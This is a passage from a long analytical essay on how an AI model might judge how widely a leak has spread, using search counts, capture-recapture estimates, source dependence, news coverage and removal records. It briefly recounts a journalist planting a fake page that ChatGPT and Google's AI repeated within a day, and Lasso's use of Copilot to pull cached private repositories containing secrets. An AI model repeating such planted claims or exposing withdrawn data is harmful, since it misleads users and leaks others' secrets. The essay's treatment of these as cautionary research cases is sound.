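A similar pattern appears with opinions. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) asked 35 models whether they agreed with each of thousands of everyday statements and whether most people would. The two answers differed only about 10% of the time. A model that shares the majority's views should give the same answer twice, so the match isn't necessarily a mistake. But over two-thirds of the models scored below the median human on a measure that combined agreeing with the majority and predicting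 its views. A model that assumes everyone shares its views might also assume everyone knows what it knows, though the study didn't test that.

Models and people also learn from different places. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with players of a Japanese quiz app on 3,968 questions. GPT-4o answered 96.6% correctly when the answer had its own Wikipedia article and 87.3% when it had no entry. The players scored 41.9% and 40.5%. They could buzz in before seeing the whole question, so their lower scores are weak evidence that they knew less, but their accuracy barely dropped when the answer had no entry. Whether a leak has a Wikipedia article may similarly affect what a model knows about it much more than what people know.

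The resulting errors can go in either direction. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) points out that a model can memorise some texts after a handful of exposures, far fewer than a person would need. It may then mistake a memo that almost nobody has read for common knowledge. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) finds that how common a term is in text doesn't consistently match how recognisable people find it. One possible reason is that people seldom write down what everyone around them already knows. If every battery engineer has read the Tarn memo but discusses it only at work, a model could wrongly judge it obscure.

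### What a test on leaks would need

To test these judgements on leaks directly, researchers would need a few hundred leaks for which somebody had counted copies at known dates, or had surveyed people about whether they had heard of the leak and whether they had read the material. The set would have to include leaks that spread moderately as well as the extremes, or the correlation would be inflated, as it was for the 2,000 names.

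The test should ask models separately how widely people know that a leak happened and how widely they know what it contained, since a single question about how well known a leak is mixes the two. It would also help to include invented leaks, such as the one at Tarn Cycles. A model that confidently ranks an invented memo as better known than real ones is judging by how the description sounds.

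## What can a web search show?

Recall and self-reports both draw on text that a developer collected months or years ago. A search tool gives the assistant evidence about the current web, so a search can show that most copies of the Tarn memo have disappeared.

Search results are easy to misread, though, because ten results about the memo could look the same whether the web holds fifty copies or five thousand. A search engine checks the query against its index, a stored record of pages that its crawler has already collected. It drops near-duplicates from the matching pages, ranks the rest and returns the top few. The search tool may then cut each page down to an extract before the model reads it.

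An empty list of results is just as ambiguous. Copies may not exist, the crawler may not have reached them, or the search engine may have delisted them. The assistant may also have searched for the wrong words, especially if the leak goes by several names.

Search is better at showing that something exists. If the assistant opens a result and finds all twelve pages of the memo, at least one copy is available now. The assistant can also roughly measure how easy the copy is to find by starting with the words an ordinary person would type and noting how far down the results it appears.

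### Why "about 10,200 results" is not a count

Many search engines have displayed an estimated total above their results, but the assistant can't rely on it because it can be far too high. *Using the Web as an Implicit Training Set* (Nakov, 2007) describes a Google query that reported 10,200 results but produced only 340 pages when Nakov asked to see them all. The engines showed at most 1,000 results for any query, so he could check this total only because the real number was small. Nobody could verify the totals for queries with more results than the limit.

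The totals are unreliable because engines are built for speed. An engine may stop scanning its index once it has enough results to show, then estimate the total from the part it has scanned. For example, an engine that finds 20 matching pages in the first 1% of its index might report 2,000 results, which would be far too high if that 1% held most of the matches. Nakov adds that some totals may include pages the engine has never collected and has found only through links.

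Different engines also gave very different totals. In June 2005, a search for "cell" returned about 60 million results on MSN Search, 397 million on Google and 637 million on Yahoo!. Even on one engine, the same query could give different totals within minutes, because its machines held different versions of the index. *U.S. academic libraries* (2013) cites studies in which the estimate changed as the user moved from one page of results to the next, partly because the engine was removing duplicates. If a leak survives mainly as identical mirrors, the assistant needs to count those duplicates.

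The totals can also include pages that don't contain the phrase. Search engines ignored punctuation when Nakov was writing, so a search for "health care" could match a sentence about people who "care about health, care about fitness". A search for "Tarn memo" might have matched a page where one sentence ended in "Tarn" and the next began with "Memo".

Rough counts can still be good enough for some comparisons. Nakov used them to work out how the words in three-noun phrases group together, such as whether "world food production" means the production of food across the world. Fluctuations in the counts usually made no statistically significant difference to his accuracy. But methods that relied on rarer phrases were less stable, and one method's accuracy on MSN Search rose from 75% to 95% in nine days. So a result count might separate a famous leak from an obscure one, but it would be a poor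 way to compare two obscure leaks.

These measurements are about twenty years old, so they can't show how large the errors are today. Search engines still have a reason to estimate, since an exact total takes a lot of computing and few users need one. A model may not receive the estimated total, because a search tool can return titles, addresses and extracts without it.

### Estimating the copies that no engine listed

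A better method, called capture–recapture, compares the lists from two search engines. Biologists use the same technique to estimate how many animals live in an area. They catch some, tag and release them, then catch a second group and count how many already have tags. If few do, the population is probably large. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) notes that people have also used the technique to estimate the number of faults in a large piece of software.

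Suppose one engine lists 40 copies of the memo, another lists 30, and 12 copies are on both lists. The second engine found 12 of the first engine's 40 copies, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the copies, then its 30 copies are 30% of the total, and the total is 100. In general, for lists of length n₁ and n₂ with m copies in common, the estimate is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

The overlap matters a great deal, as the table shows for the same two list lengths.

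| Copies on both lists | Different copies seen | Estimated total | Estimated copies on neither list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 46 | 50 | 4 |
| 12 | 58 | 100 | 42 |
| 3 | 67 | 400 | 333 |

When the overlap is tiny, the estimate is very unstable. With two shared copies instead of three, it would jump from 400 to 600, and with none the formula would divide by zero. In 1951 the statistician Douglas Chapman proposed a correction that avoids this:

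N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

When the overlap is 12, the method gives an estimate of about 97 copies, and the usual approximation for its error gives a 95% interval of roughly 65 to 129. We can use it to distinguish a hundred copies from a thousand, but hardly a hundred from seventy.

That interval assumes the engines pick copies independently of each other and that every copy has the same chance of being listed. Neither is likely, because engines tend to favour the same popular, well-linked sites. Write pᵢ for the chance that the first engine lists copy i and qᵢ for the chance that the second does. On average, the method gives roughly

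estimate ≈ true total / (1 + c), where c = cov(p, q) / (p̄ × q̄)

Here p̄ and q̄ are the average chances, and cov(p, q) is the covariance of p and q, which is positive when copies that are easy for one engine to find are also easy for the other. A positive covariance lowers the estimate.

The error can be large. Suppose there are 100 copies, 20 on popular sites and 80 on obscure ones, and each engine has a 90% chance of listing a popular copy and a 10% chance of listing an obscure one. Each would list about 26 copies, with 17 in common, which gives an estimated total of 40. The two lists would contain 35 different copies, so the engines would have missed 65 copies rather than the estimated five.

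The estimate can also be too high, for example if one engine mainly covers German sites and the other mainly English ones, because they will share few copies even if each is thorough. Removing duplicates can have the same effect. If each engine collapses forty identical mirrors into one result, the two might show different mirrors and have no copies in common.

### Sizing the web from its overlaps

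In 1998, Lawrence and Giles used this method on the web, comparing the results of six search engines to estimate how many pages engines could index. They recognised that their figure was a lower bound, because the engines tended to index the same pages. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) reports that Dobra and Fienberg reanalysed the same data in 2004, allowing some pages to be easier to find than others, and got an estimate about 2.5 times as high. According to Grefenstette and Nioche's *Estimation of English and non-English Language Use on the WWW*, Lawrence and Giles had an estimate of 800 million pages by February 1999.

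The search engines of that period returned mostly different results. *A Comparison of Source Distribution and Result Overlap in Web Search Engines* (2022) cites a 2006 study by Spink and colleagues in which 84.9% of results came from only one engine and 1.1% came from all of them. Google's and Bing's results later overlapped much more. *On Low Overlap Among Search Results of Academic Search Engines* (2017) suggests that better coverage and more mature ranking may explain the increase, but that the engines may also copy results from each other. If they do, the assistant can't treat a high overlap as a sign that the two lists are nearly complete.

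Academic search engines provide a more recent test. In 2014, Khabsa and Giles compared Google Scholar with Microsoft Academic Search and estimated that the web held 114 million scholarly documents in English, 87% of which Google Scholar covered. In *About the size of Google Scholar* (2014), Orduña-Malea, Ayllón and colleagues thought the total was probably too low, partly because both engines missed material in university repositories and elsewhere. They also criticised the sample, which took ten papers from each field regardless of the field's size. The calculation also needed the size of Microsoft's database, for which they found three figures in May 2014, ranging from 39.9 to 45.9 million. But in *Methods for estimating the size of Google Scholar* (2015), they credited the method with avoiding the problems of Google Scholar's own search functions.

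To apply the method to a leak, an assistant would need tools that search two separate indexes. It would need long lists of results from both, because engines are most likely to return the same pages in their top ten. *Citation Analysis with Mark-and-Recapture* (2015) compared up to 500 results from each academic engine, though it treated the engines as independent for simplicity. The assistant would also have to open each result to check that it contains the memo, since many pages would only discuss it.

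If copies are removed between the two searches, the estimate can also be too high for the number still available. Suppose there are 100 copies, the first engine lists 40, and half of all the copies then disappear at random before the second search. The second engine finds 30% of the remaining 50, so it lists 15 copies, of which about 6 are on the first list. The estimate is 40 × 15 / 6 = 100, the number of copies at the time of the first search. An assistant that ran its searches a month apart, during such a wave of removals, would therefore overestimate availability by a factor of two. Running both searches on the same day mostly avoids this, though an engine's index may still list pages that have been removed.

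No version of capture–recapture can count copies that neither search engine can list, such as those in closed chat groups or behind a forum's login page. In month twelve, the only remaining copy of the Tarn memo is in a closed chat group, so both lists would be empty. The method estimates how many copies search engines could find, which for some leaks is a small part of availability.

### How many sources are behind the pages?

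Every mirror of the memo makes it easier to get, since a reader can use any of them. But to determine whether many people came across the leak separately, or whether it happened at all, the assistant has to count independent sources. Fifty pages about the memo might be machine-written rewrites of one forum post. Some might cite one another, so that following the links never leads to anybody who has read the memo.

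There is a simple formula for how much such pages are worth. If k reports have normally distributed errors of equal size, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, they carry as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent reports. Fifty pages with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about two independent ones. Adding more pages hardly helps, because the value can never exceed 1/ρ, which is two in this case.

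The assistant doesn't know ρ, and *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves that no rule can recover it from the reports' content and general reliability alone. Suppose two pages state that the memo is genuine, each page is right 80% of the time, and the assistant starts with no opinion. The probability that the memo is genuine is then 94% if the pages are independent, but 80% if one copied the other. The pages could have the same text in both cases, so an assistant that sees only the text can't give the right answer in both. It needs outside evidence, such as publication dates, links or a mistake that both pages share.

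Models often don't discount repetition even when they can see that the copies come from one source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting facts about invented people and organisations, one version from a government agency and the other from a social media user. The models generally preferred the government's version. When the same user's version appeared twice, all 13 switched to it, with an average shift of 30 percentage points. Attributing the two copies to different users raised the shift only slightly, to 34 points. When both users' names appeared above a single copy, the shift was only 6 points. The models apparently responded much more to repeated text than to the number of people behind it. Telling them to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences.

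The way a search tool divides its results can have a similar effect. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) gave four small models the same 160 words from one document, in the same order, either as one record or as four. Splitting the words into four records raised their influence on the answer by 10 to 33 percentage points. If a search tool returns four extracts from one long article about the Tarn memo, a model may give that article more weight than if the same text came in one piece.

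Larger models can recognise a shared source and still count it twice. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested GPT-5.5 on medical papers, where one clinical trial often produces several publications. For a migraine drug, the model correctly identified the paper from an independent trial in all ten attempts. In separate conversations about the same evidence, it marked a second paper from the original trial as independent corroboration all five times. The same happened with the other two drug treatments in the original test. Telling the model to group papers by trial removed the error in two later cases, so the failure may be fixable, though two cases are limited evidence.

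*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested how models' choices changed when reports did or didn't come from independent evidence. The difference moved GPT-5.4's choices by 70 percentage points but GPT-6 Sol's by less than one. In a separate test where two sources disagreed, GPT-6 Sol always sided with the one that had the better record, so it may have judged reports by reliability alone. An assistant that did this with leaks might give too much weight to several reputable sites repeating one another.

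The best current models account for dependence between reports very well when they are told how strong it is. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave models six reports from two sources, each report correct 65% of the time, and stated the correlation between reports from the same source. At a correlation of 0.3, three agreeing reports from one source provide as much evidence as 1.70 independent reports. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both weighted them at 1.70, while Claude Haiku 5.5, with reasoning switched off, weighted them at 2.64. When the three reports were completely dependent, and so equivalent to one, Haiku still weighted them at 2.9.

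The effect of telling a model to count each source only once depended on the model and the evidence. The instruction helped Haiku when the reports were fully dependent and hurt it when they were independent. Opus and Sol followed it exactly, so when the reports had independent errors, they threw away useful evidence and gave worse answers. For a leak, the instruction would be right for fifty rewrites of one forum post but wrong for several reporters who had each obtained and read the memo, even if they all got it from the same engineer.

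Web pages rarely come with a stated correlation, so Shao and colleagues' result is a best case. Before combining the pages, an assistant would have to trace each one back to whoever first saw the memo. Pages it can't trace shouldn't count as separate sources just because they have different addresses.

### One invented page

Sometimes the only source is false. In 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, published a page on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by how well they ate hot dogs. He invented a contest in South Dakota and put himself first. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google were repeating the ranking to people who asked, as he recalls in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*.

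Germain's choice of subject made this easy. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's data show a flat line for searches on the topic, so his page had almost no competition. He also invented a ranking of traffic police by hula hoop skill. When his interviewer searched for it during their conversation, Google's AI summary described two officers who don't exist.

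A rival journalist then published a page naming herself champion, but it failed to displace him. Germain thinks his page had an advantage because other pages had already mentioned his claim, including his BBC article explaining that it was false. If he is right, a correction can make a false claim more prominent in search. Similarly, an assistant that counted pages about a supposed leak might count denials as evidence that the leak had spread.

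Obscure leaks have the same problem because few other pages mention them. Somebody could invent a Tarn memo, publish one page about it, and find an assistant describing it as a known leak the next day. If other sites then republished the assistant's answer, a later search would return several pages that all traced back to the invention. Germain advises finding the original source of anything important and checking it. If a search for a leak leads back to a single page with no document and no named witness, it is weak evidence that the leak happened.

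### What an agent can find and what people know

An assistant working as an agent can run dozens of searches, follow links, try other languages and guess file names, so it can find pages that hardly any person would. OpenAI released a test of this skill, BrowseComp, in April 2025, with 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. OpenAI's Deep Research agent answered about half of them. People working without AI gave up on about 70% of the questions they tried, after searching for up to two hours. Agents have become much more capable since then.

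The better an agent is at searching, the less its success shows about how easily other people could find a leak. By month four, a person needs the exact file name and some patience to find the Tarn memo, but an agent might find it in a minute. If the agent then reported that the memo was easy to find online, it would be describing its own abilities. It would do better to record what the search required. Almost anyone can easily find a copy that appears in a search for "Tarn battery memo", but not one that takes sixty queries and a guessed file name.

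An AI agent also weakens the "practical obscurity" that the US Supreme Court saw in scattered records, because it can do much of the work of gathering them in minutes. If most people have such an agent, a leak can become easier to find without anyone posting another copy. An assistant should therefore judge separately how easily a person could find the leak with an ordinary search engine and with an agent, since the difference may be large.

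Neither judgement shows how many people the leak reached. A page's rank in the results doesn't show how many visitors it had, and a page that no longer exists may have had a million. Data on what people search for, like the flat line for hot dog contests, are a closer measure of public interest than the number of pages. But they miss anyone who received the memo from a colleague, and they count people who searched for it and never found a copy.

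## What does news coverage show?

Many search results about a leak will be news articles. A reporter can write one without having seen the leaked material, or can see it and choose not to share any of it. Articles are therefore good evidence that people know the leak happened, but much weaker evidence that anyone can read what leaked.

Counting news articles can make a leak seem more or less widespread than it is. Newspapers may write at length about a document that the public can't open, or print nothing about a leak that thousands of people are discussing.

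### A dossier that three newsrooms kept back

On 22 July 2024, someone using the name "Robert" began emailing Politico and offered material from inside Donald Trump's presidential campaign, including a 271-page dossier on the weaknesses of his running mate, J.D. Vance. *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* received similar material. US prosecutors later charged three men with hacking the campaign on Iran's behalf.

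Politico broke the story on 10 August. According to TheWrap's *News Outlets Receive Hacked Trump Campaign Material, but Refrain From Publishing*, all three outlets described the material only vaguely. An opinion piece in Common Dreams quotes Politico's explanation that the documents' origins were more newsworthy than their contents.

In early September, there were many articles about a leaked Vance dossier, but every newsroom known to have it had chosen not to publish it. An assistant that counted articles could easily have concluded that anyone could read the dossier. The coverage also didn't show the dossier's further spread. Popular Information's *The Trump campaign is still being hacked* reports that Robert contacted another newsletter on 18 September and later sent it the full document.

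The journalist Ken Klippenstein published the dossier on Substack, a newsletter platform, on 26 September. Anyone with the link could read it, but several companies quickly made it harder to find. Within a few hours, X suspended Klippenstein's account, which had more than 500,000 followers. Stars and Stripes (2024) reports that some users' accounts were locked after they shared his newsletter. The Substack newsletter Hamish adds that people couldn't find the dossier on Facebook, Instagram or Google Drive either.

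X said that Klippenstein had exposed Vance's addresses and most of his Social Security number. Straight Arrow News' *Journalist banned from X after posting leaked JD Vance dossier* reports that Klippenstein then removed the sensitive details and reposted the document. So the dossier stayed available, but its most private details became harder to get.

Counting articles would have shown little of this. The count was already high in August, when the public had no copy, and many of the September articles were about Klippenstein's ban. To learn that the document had become public, an assistant would have had to read the articles and find the sentence saying that Klippenstein had posted it.

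### Almost two years of silence

In February 2022, someone working for the British government accidentally released a dataset about Afghans who had applied to move to the UK, generally because they had worked for the UK or had other links to it. The dataset had 33,000 lines, linked to about 18,800 applicants, according to Paul Rimmer, a retired official who later reviewed the case for the government (Rimmer (2025), in *The Independent Policy Review*). The Ministry of Defence learned of the leak on 14 August 2023, when an anonymous Facebook user posted the details of ten applicants.

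Journalists found out about the Afghan data breach within days. *Afghan data breach super injunction ‘deeply disturbing’ for press freedom* (Brooker, 2025) reports that David Williams of the *Daily Mail* contacted the ministry on 17 August and Lewis Goodall of the podcast *The News Agents* did so on 22 August. Both organisations agreed not to publish, according to *MOD v Persons Unknown* (Chamberlain, 2025), a ruling by the High Court judge who took over the case.

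The ministry still wanted an injunction in case other outlets obtained the material. On 1 September, another judge granted more than it had asked for, a superinjunction that banned anyone from disclosing the leak or the existence of the order. In *PJS v News Group Newspapers*, by contrast, English papers could report that a celebrity had an injunction.

The media never mentioned the leak while the order was in force, as Chamberlain (2025) noted in *Ministry of Defence v Global Media and Entertainment Limited* when he lifted it on 15 July 2025. The closest they came was a line by Larisa Brown, defence editor of *The Times*. She told MPs that the ministry had let her write that a minister had asked a general whether he would resign over "a national security incident" (House of Commons Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025)). Readers could not have guessed from this that a dataset had leaked.

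An assistant counting news articles in June 2025 would have found none about the leak and might have concluded that it was obscure or had never happened. By then, one law firm had more than 600 clients who knew of some kind of data breach and were considering claims.

After July 2025, the same assistant might make the opposite error and conclude that the dataset was everywhere. That month the Defence Secretary told Parliament about the leak, which became famous within a day. Newspapers reported it at length and were still covering it in August 2026, when *MoD Afghan data breach was a 'foreseeable systemic failure', MPs find* (Markson, 2026) reported the conclusions of a parliamentary inquiry. But the dataset itself may hardly have spread. The High Court still forbids anyone to publish personal data from it without permission, most recently in *Ministry of Defence -v- Global Media and Entertainment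 Limited and others* (2026).

### How far had the Afghan data travelled?

With no news articles to draw on, the courts had to estimate the leak's spread from other evidence. In a May 2024 judgment, kept secret until 2025, Chamberlain thought there was a "significant possibility" that the Taliban already knew the dataset existed. The Facebook post had been up for four days in a group of about 1,300 members and had drawn 7 replies and 22 emoji reactions. Officials had sent a warning to about 1,800 people in Pakistan, and applicants were discussing the leak on WhatsApp. Someone known in court as Person A had also alerted five applicants in Afghanistan, who would reportedly have passed the warning to at least 65 families by telephone.

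Nearly all of this evidence concerns the event of the leak rather than its content. The Facebook post exposed about one applicant in 1,900, and the official warning did not reveal the extent of the leak. Chamberlain connected the event to the content by considering what the Taliban would do if they knew of the dataset. The ministry's own evidence suggested that they would probably have obtained it. That inference is reasonable about a government with strong motives and many agents, but not about most people who hear of a leak.

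Chamberlain decided to lift the order, and the ministry appealed. Among other things, it complained that he had treated reports that some Taliban-aligned people might know of "a" dataset as evidence that the Taliban might have "the" dataset. The appeal judges restored the order at the end of a hearing in June 2024 without needing to settle this point. Vos, Singh and Warby explained in *Ministry of Defence v Global Media and Entertainment Limited* (2025) that publicity would turn a "real possibility" that the Taliban had the data into a "virtual certainty". On this view, coverage can spread a leak as well as reveal how far it has spread.

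In his review, finished in June 2025, Rimmer concluded that the dataset itself, as opposed to the knowledge that some "data" had been lost, might not have spread nearly as widely as officials had first feared. The law firm's 667 clients, 154 of them in Afghanistan, knew about the breach, but this does not show that they had the file. Any who did would have had good reason not to pass it on. Some of the talk among Afghans may have been about other datasets.

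The distinction is convincing, but the estimate is less secure. The superinjunction also bound Rimmer, who later told MPs that he couldn't freely question people who didn't already know about the breach (House of Commons Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026)). He found no clear evidence that the Taliban had the dataset, but he wrote that nobody could ever be certain the breach was contained. Nobody seems to have counted the copies, but the Free Speech Union, a campaign group, quotes an email sent to two MPs in August 2023, in which the sender claimed to have a copy and said the Taliban had one too.

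The review also noted that the Taliban had inherited payroll, medical and biometric records from the previous Afghan government, so they probably already had much of the key information without the leaked file. Many leaks contain facts that are also available elsewhere, so an assistant may have to estimate separately how widely a document has spread and how widely people know the facts in it.

### Months on Discord before the first story

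A leak can spread for weeks before the press reports it, even when no court order or agreement keeps the press silent. Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, shared classified Pentagon documents on Discord, a chat service divided into separate groups. By early 2023 he was posting photographs of them to a group of a few dozen people. Around the start of March, someone copied many of them to a larger group, and some then reached a group for Minecraft players. In early April, copies appeared on the message board 4chan and on Telegram. *The New York Times* reported the leak on 6 April.

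For about three months, then, an assistant counting articles would have found none while the documents spread from group to group. Later that April, the *Times* reported that an account matching Teixeira's had been posting intelligence to another group, with about 600 members, since February 2022, so the delay was even longer. The first articles about a leak can therefore understate how far it has already spread.

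Once the press noticed these documents, it treated them very differently from the Vance dossier. Newspapers reported in detail the documents' information about the war in Ukraine and American spying on allies. Millions of people learned some of this information, though far fewer saw the documents.

A lack of articles is evidence of limited spread only if reporters would probably have written about a leak that had spread widely. Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 20% chance that thousands of people know about a leak. It expects no articles 10% of the time if they do and 90% of the time if they don't. Finding none should lower its estimate to

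(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 3%

But if a court has barred the press from reporting a leak, there will be no articles however widely it has spread, and the estimate should stay at 20%. A superinjunction also bars reporting that the injunction exists, so the assistant can't know which calculation applies. It can recognise other reasons why a widely spread leak might have no coverage, such as the leak being only a few days old or, for a model without search, happening shortly before the model's training cutoff.

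### One report on many sites

News organisations often syndicate, or republish, one another's work. In August 2024, David Bauder of the Associated Press, a news agency, wrote about the newsrooms that had held back the Vance dossier. Fortune ran his report as *Why The New York Times, Washington Post, and Politico won’t print leaked* (Bauder, 2024), and ABC News and The Philadelphia Inquirer both ran it as *News outlets were leaked insider material from the Trump campaign* (2024). The following month, ScheerPost and AlterNet both reprinted Common Dreams' *X Suspends Journalist Ken Klippenstein Over Publication of JD Vance Dossier* (2024).

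The six pages therefore contain only two separate reports. Reprints repeat all of the original's errors, so any number of them should count as one report when judging whether something happened. Comparing titles can miss reprints such as Fortune's, which has a different headline. Comparing opening sentences works better here, since all three versions of Bauder's report begin with the same one. A byline or agency credit also helps, if the search tool's extract includes it.

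Reprints matter for estimating how many people have heard of the leak, because each site has its own readers. An assistant should count Bauder's report once when deciding whether the leak is real and three times when estimating the report's audience, allowing for people who read more than one of the sites.

News outlets that report on a leak independently may still have the same source. Politico, the *Times* and the *Post* each received the Vance material themselves, so their reports are better evidence of the leak than three reprints of one story would be. But all three apparently got it from Robert, so their coverage doesn't show whether anyone else had a copy.

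### Which readers, and what kind of proof?

The outlets that cover a leak give some indication of who knows about it. Brooker's article appeared in Press Gazette, which covers the news industry, and Markson's in Civil Service World, which is for government officials. Neither article suggests that the general public knows about the Afghan leak, but the coverage in national papers does. For the Tarn memo, one article in a trade magazine for battery engineers might be better evidence of whether the memo has reached people who could use it than a dozen in national newspapers. The engineers may also need less of the text, since a short technical summary could tell them most of what matters.

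A quoted passage in an article suggests that the reporter has seen at least part of the leaked material, or has copied the quotation from someone who has. Every reader of the article then sees that passage too. A link is evidence that a copy was online when the article appeared, but the assistant has to open the link to find out whether the copy is still there.

Official confirmation is strong evidence that a leak happened but almost no evidence of who has the content. The Washington Examiner quotes the Trump campaign as saying that the dossier had been "obtained illegally from foreign sources", which confirmed the theft without giving readers any of the text. Confirming a leak also doesn't authenticate every copy. One of the Pentagon documents circulated in a version with altered casualty figures, so someone could have had a leaked document that was partly false.

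### Grading articles by what they pass on

An assistant could grade each article by how much of the leaked material a reader can get from it, rather than only counting articles. The following scale is a simple, untested way to do this.

| Grade | What the article gives its readers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A hint that something happened | The "national security incident" in *The Times* |
| 1 | The fact of the leak and the type of material | Reports in August 2024 of a 271-page dossier on Vance |
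| 2 | Some of the content, quoted or summarised | Reports in April 2023 on what the Pentagon documents said about Ukraine |
| 3 | Directions to a copy | Reports that Klippenstein had put the dossier on his Substack |
| 4 | The document itself | Klippenstein's post |

The highest grade matters more than the average or the total for estimating availability, because one grade 4 page puts a copy online and grade 1 articles don't, even if there are five hundred of them. The number of separate articles and the size of their audiences are more useful for estimating how many people know about the event. Grade 2 articles spread part of the content, so the assistant should note which part.

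The assistant should also date each grade, because grades can fall. A grade 3 article drops to grade 1 or 2 when the copy it points to disappears, even if the article itself hasn't changed. The assistant should check the copy as well as the link, since a page like Klippenstein's can stay up after its author has removed the most sensitive details.

The national newspaper's story about the Tarn memo is grade 1 if it says only that the memo concerns battery fires, and grade 2 if it describes what the engineer found.

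## Can the signals separate a public leak from a niche or suppressed one?

By month four, the Tarn memo is a suppressed leak, because most hosts have deleted their copies after receiving notices from the firm's lawyers. The signals about it conflict. Coverage in a national newspaper suggests a public leak, which anyone can find and many people have read, but a search turns up hardly any copies, which suggests a niche leak, whose content only a small community has seen.

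To recognise suppression, an assistant needs evidence that copies once existed and that somebody removed them. The public record of a removal ranges from detailed to nonexistent, depending on the method.

### What removal leaves behind

Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a copyright owner can send a website a notice that identifies the work and the addresses of the infringing copies. No judge reviews the notice first. Hosts have good reason to comply, because the law protects them from liability for what their users post if they remove the copies quickly.

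GitHub, a site where programmers share code, keeps unusually good records of these removals. It posts each valid notice in a public archive, after taking out personal information and any addresses where it couldn't confirm a violation. The page of a removed project links to the notice, where an assistant can learn that a copy existed, who objected to it and when. An ordinary dead link is much less informative, because the uploader may have lost interest or the site may have closed.

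A search engine can also delist a page, leaving it out of the results. The page stays online but is harder to find. When Google delists a page over copyright, it usually adds a message below the results that links to the request in Lumen, a public archive where Google and some other companies send the removal requests they receive.

Privacy delistings are harder to detect. Since 2014, people in the European Union have been able to ask search engines to drop certain results from searches for their names, though the same pages can still appear in other searches. On most searches for a person's name, Google has shown a warning that results may be missing, whether or not it removed any, so the warning isn't evidence of a removal. An assistant's search tool may also leave out such messages.

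A platform ban removes an account or a whole community, along with any discussion of the leak there. X's suspension of Ken Klippenstein over the Vance dossier made national news, but a ban on an unknown user leaves little more than a page saying that the account is gone. Platforms publish transparency reports, but these mostly contain totals, which can't be used to look up a particular leak. For example, Van der Sar reports in *Reddit’s Copyright Removals Rise as Repeat Infringer Bans Drop* that Reddit removed 258,855 items over copyright in the first half of 2026 and banned 118 communities for repeat infringement.

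The reports also show how often platforms turn requests down. Reddit removed 55% of the items that copyright owners reported. The Wikimedia Foundation (2026), which runs Wikipedia, granted three of the 14 DMCA requests it received in the same six months. A request in Lumen is therefore evidence that somebody wanted a page removed, but the assistant has to check whether the page is still there.

A lack of removal records is weak evidence that nobody suppressed a leak. The Lumen database holds only the removal requests that companies choose to send it, a lawyer's private email to a forum owner leaves no public trace, and a superinjunction like the one over the Afghan dataset bans reporting of its own existence.

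Removal records also cover many things that never leaked. In November 2026, GitHub processed a complaint from the games publisher Take-Two against 3,007 repositories (project folders) connected with an unofficial attempt to adapt the console game *Grand Theft Auto VI* for PCs. The Geek's *Rockstar продолжает войну с фанатскими портами GTA VI* reports that by early December, Take-Two had sent 11 notices affecting about 7,800 repositories. GeekRadar's *Why one GTA VI takedown on GitHub covered 3,007 repositories* (2026) points out that the number of repositories doesn't show how many people played the game on a PC.

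Repository counts are misleading because a single notice can cover a network of forks, which are copies that GitHub keeps linked to the original project. One popular project can therefore dominate the totals. GitHub removed 6,358 projects in the second half of 2023 and 18,472 in the first half of 2024, and GitHub's *The nuances and challenges of moderating a code collaboration platform* attributes most of the jump to one takedown. In 2025, GitHub processed 2,661 notices that affected 47,228 repositories, nearly half of them in two months, according to TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims*.

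### Copies that only an assistant can read

An assistant can sometimes still read a page after its owner has withdrawn it. In 2024, the AI security company Lasso found that Microsoft's assistant Copilot could return content from one of Lasso's own private GitHub repositories. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had cached a copy while the repository was public, and Copilot was using that copy.

Lasso (2025) then extracted more than 20,000 repositories in this way and counted over 16,000 affected organisations. The repositories contained more than 300 private keys, tokens and other secrets. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1174* describes the repositories as public only briefly before their owners hid or deleted them. Lasso told Microsoft about the problem in November 2024. TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories exposed via Microsoft Copilot* reports that Microsoft called the caching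 behaviour "acceptable". Microsoft still closed public access to Bing's cache in January 2025. Lasso warned that Copilot and similar tools might still return data that people could no longer see through an ordinary search.

If a search tool returns all twelve pages of the Tarn memo from a cache, the assistant could count a copy that no user can open. To avoid this, it should fetch the original address and check whether the page still loads. Even if the page doesn't load, the memo is still slightly available to anyone using that assistant, because the assistant could repeat the text. The cached text is also almost no evidence of reach, since a repository that was public for an hour may have had no human readers.

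### The Claude Code leak

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic released version 2.1.88 of Claude Code, its programming assistant, through the public registry where developers download software packages. Companies usually ship such programs in a compressed form that people can hardly read. By mistake, Anthropic included a source map, a debugging file that connects the compressed code to the original. The map pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage that held the readable source code, with nearly 2,000 files and about 500,000 lines, as Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reported that day. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said that releasing an update involved a few manual steps and that his team had got one of them wrong.

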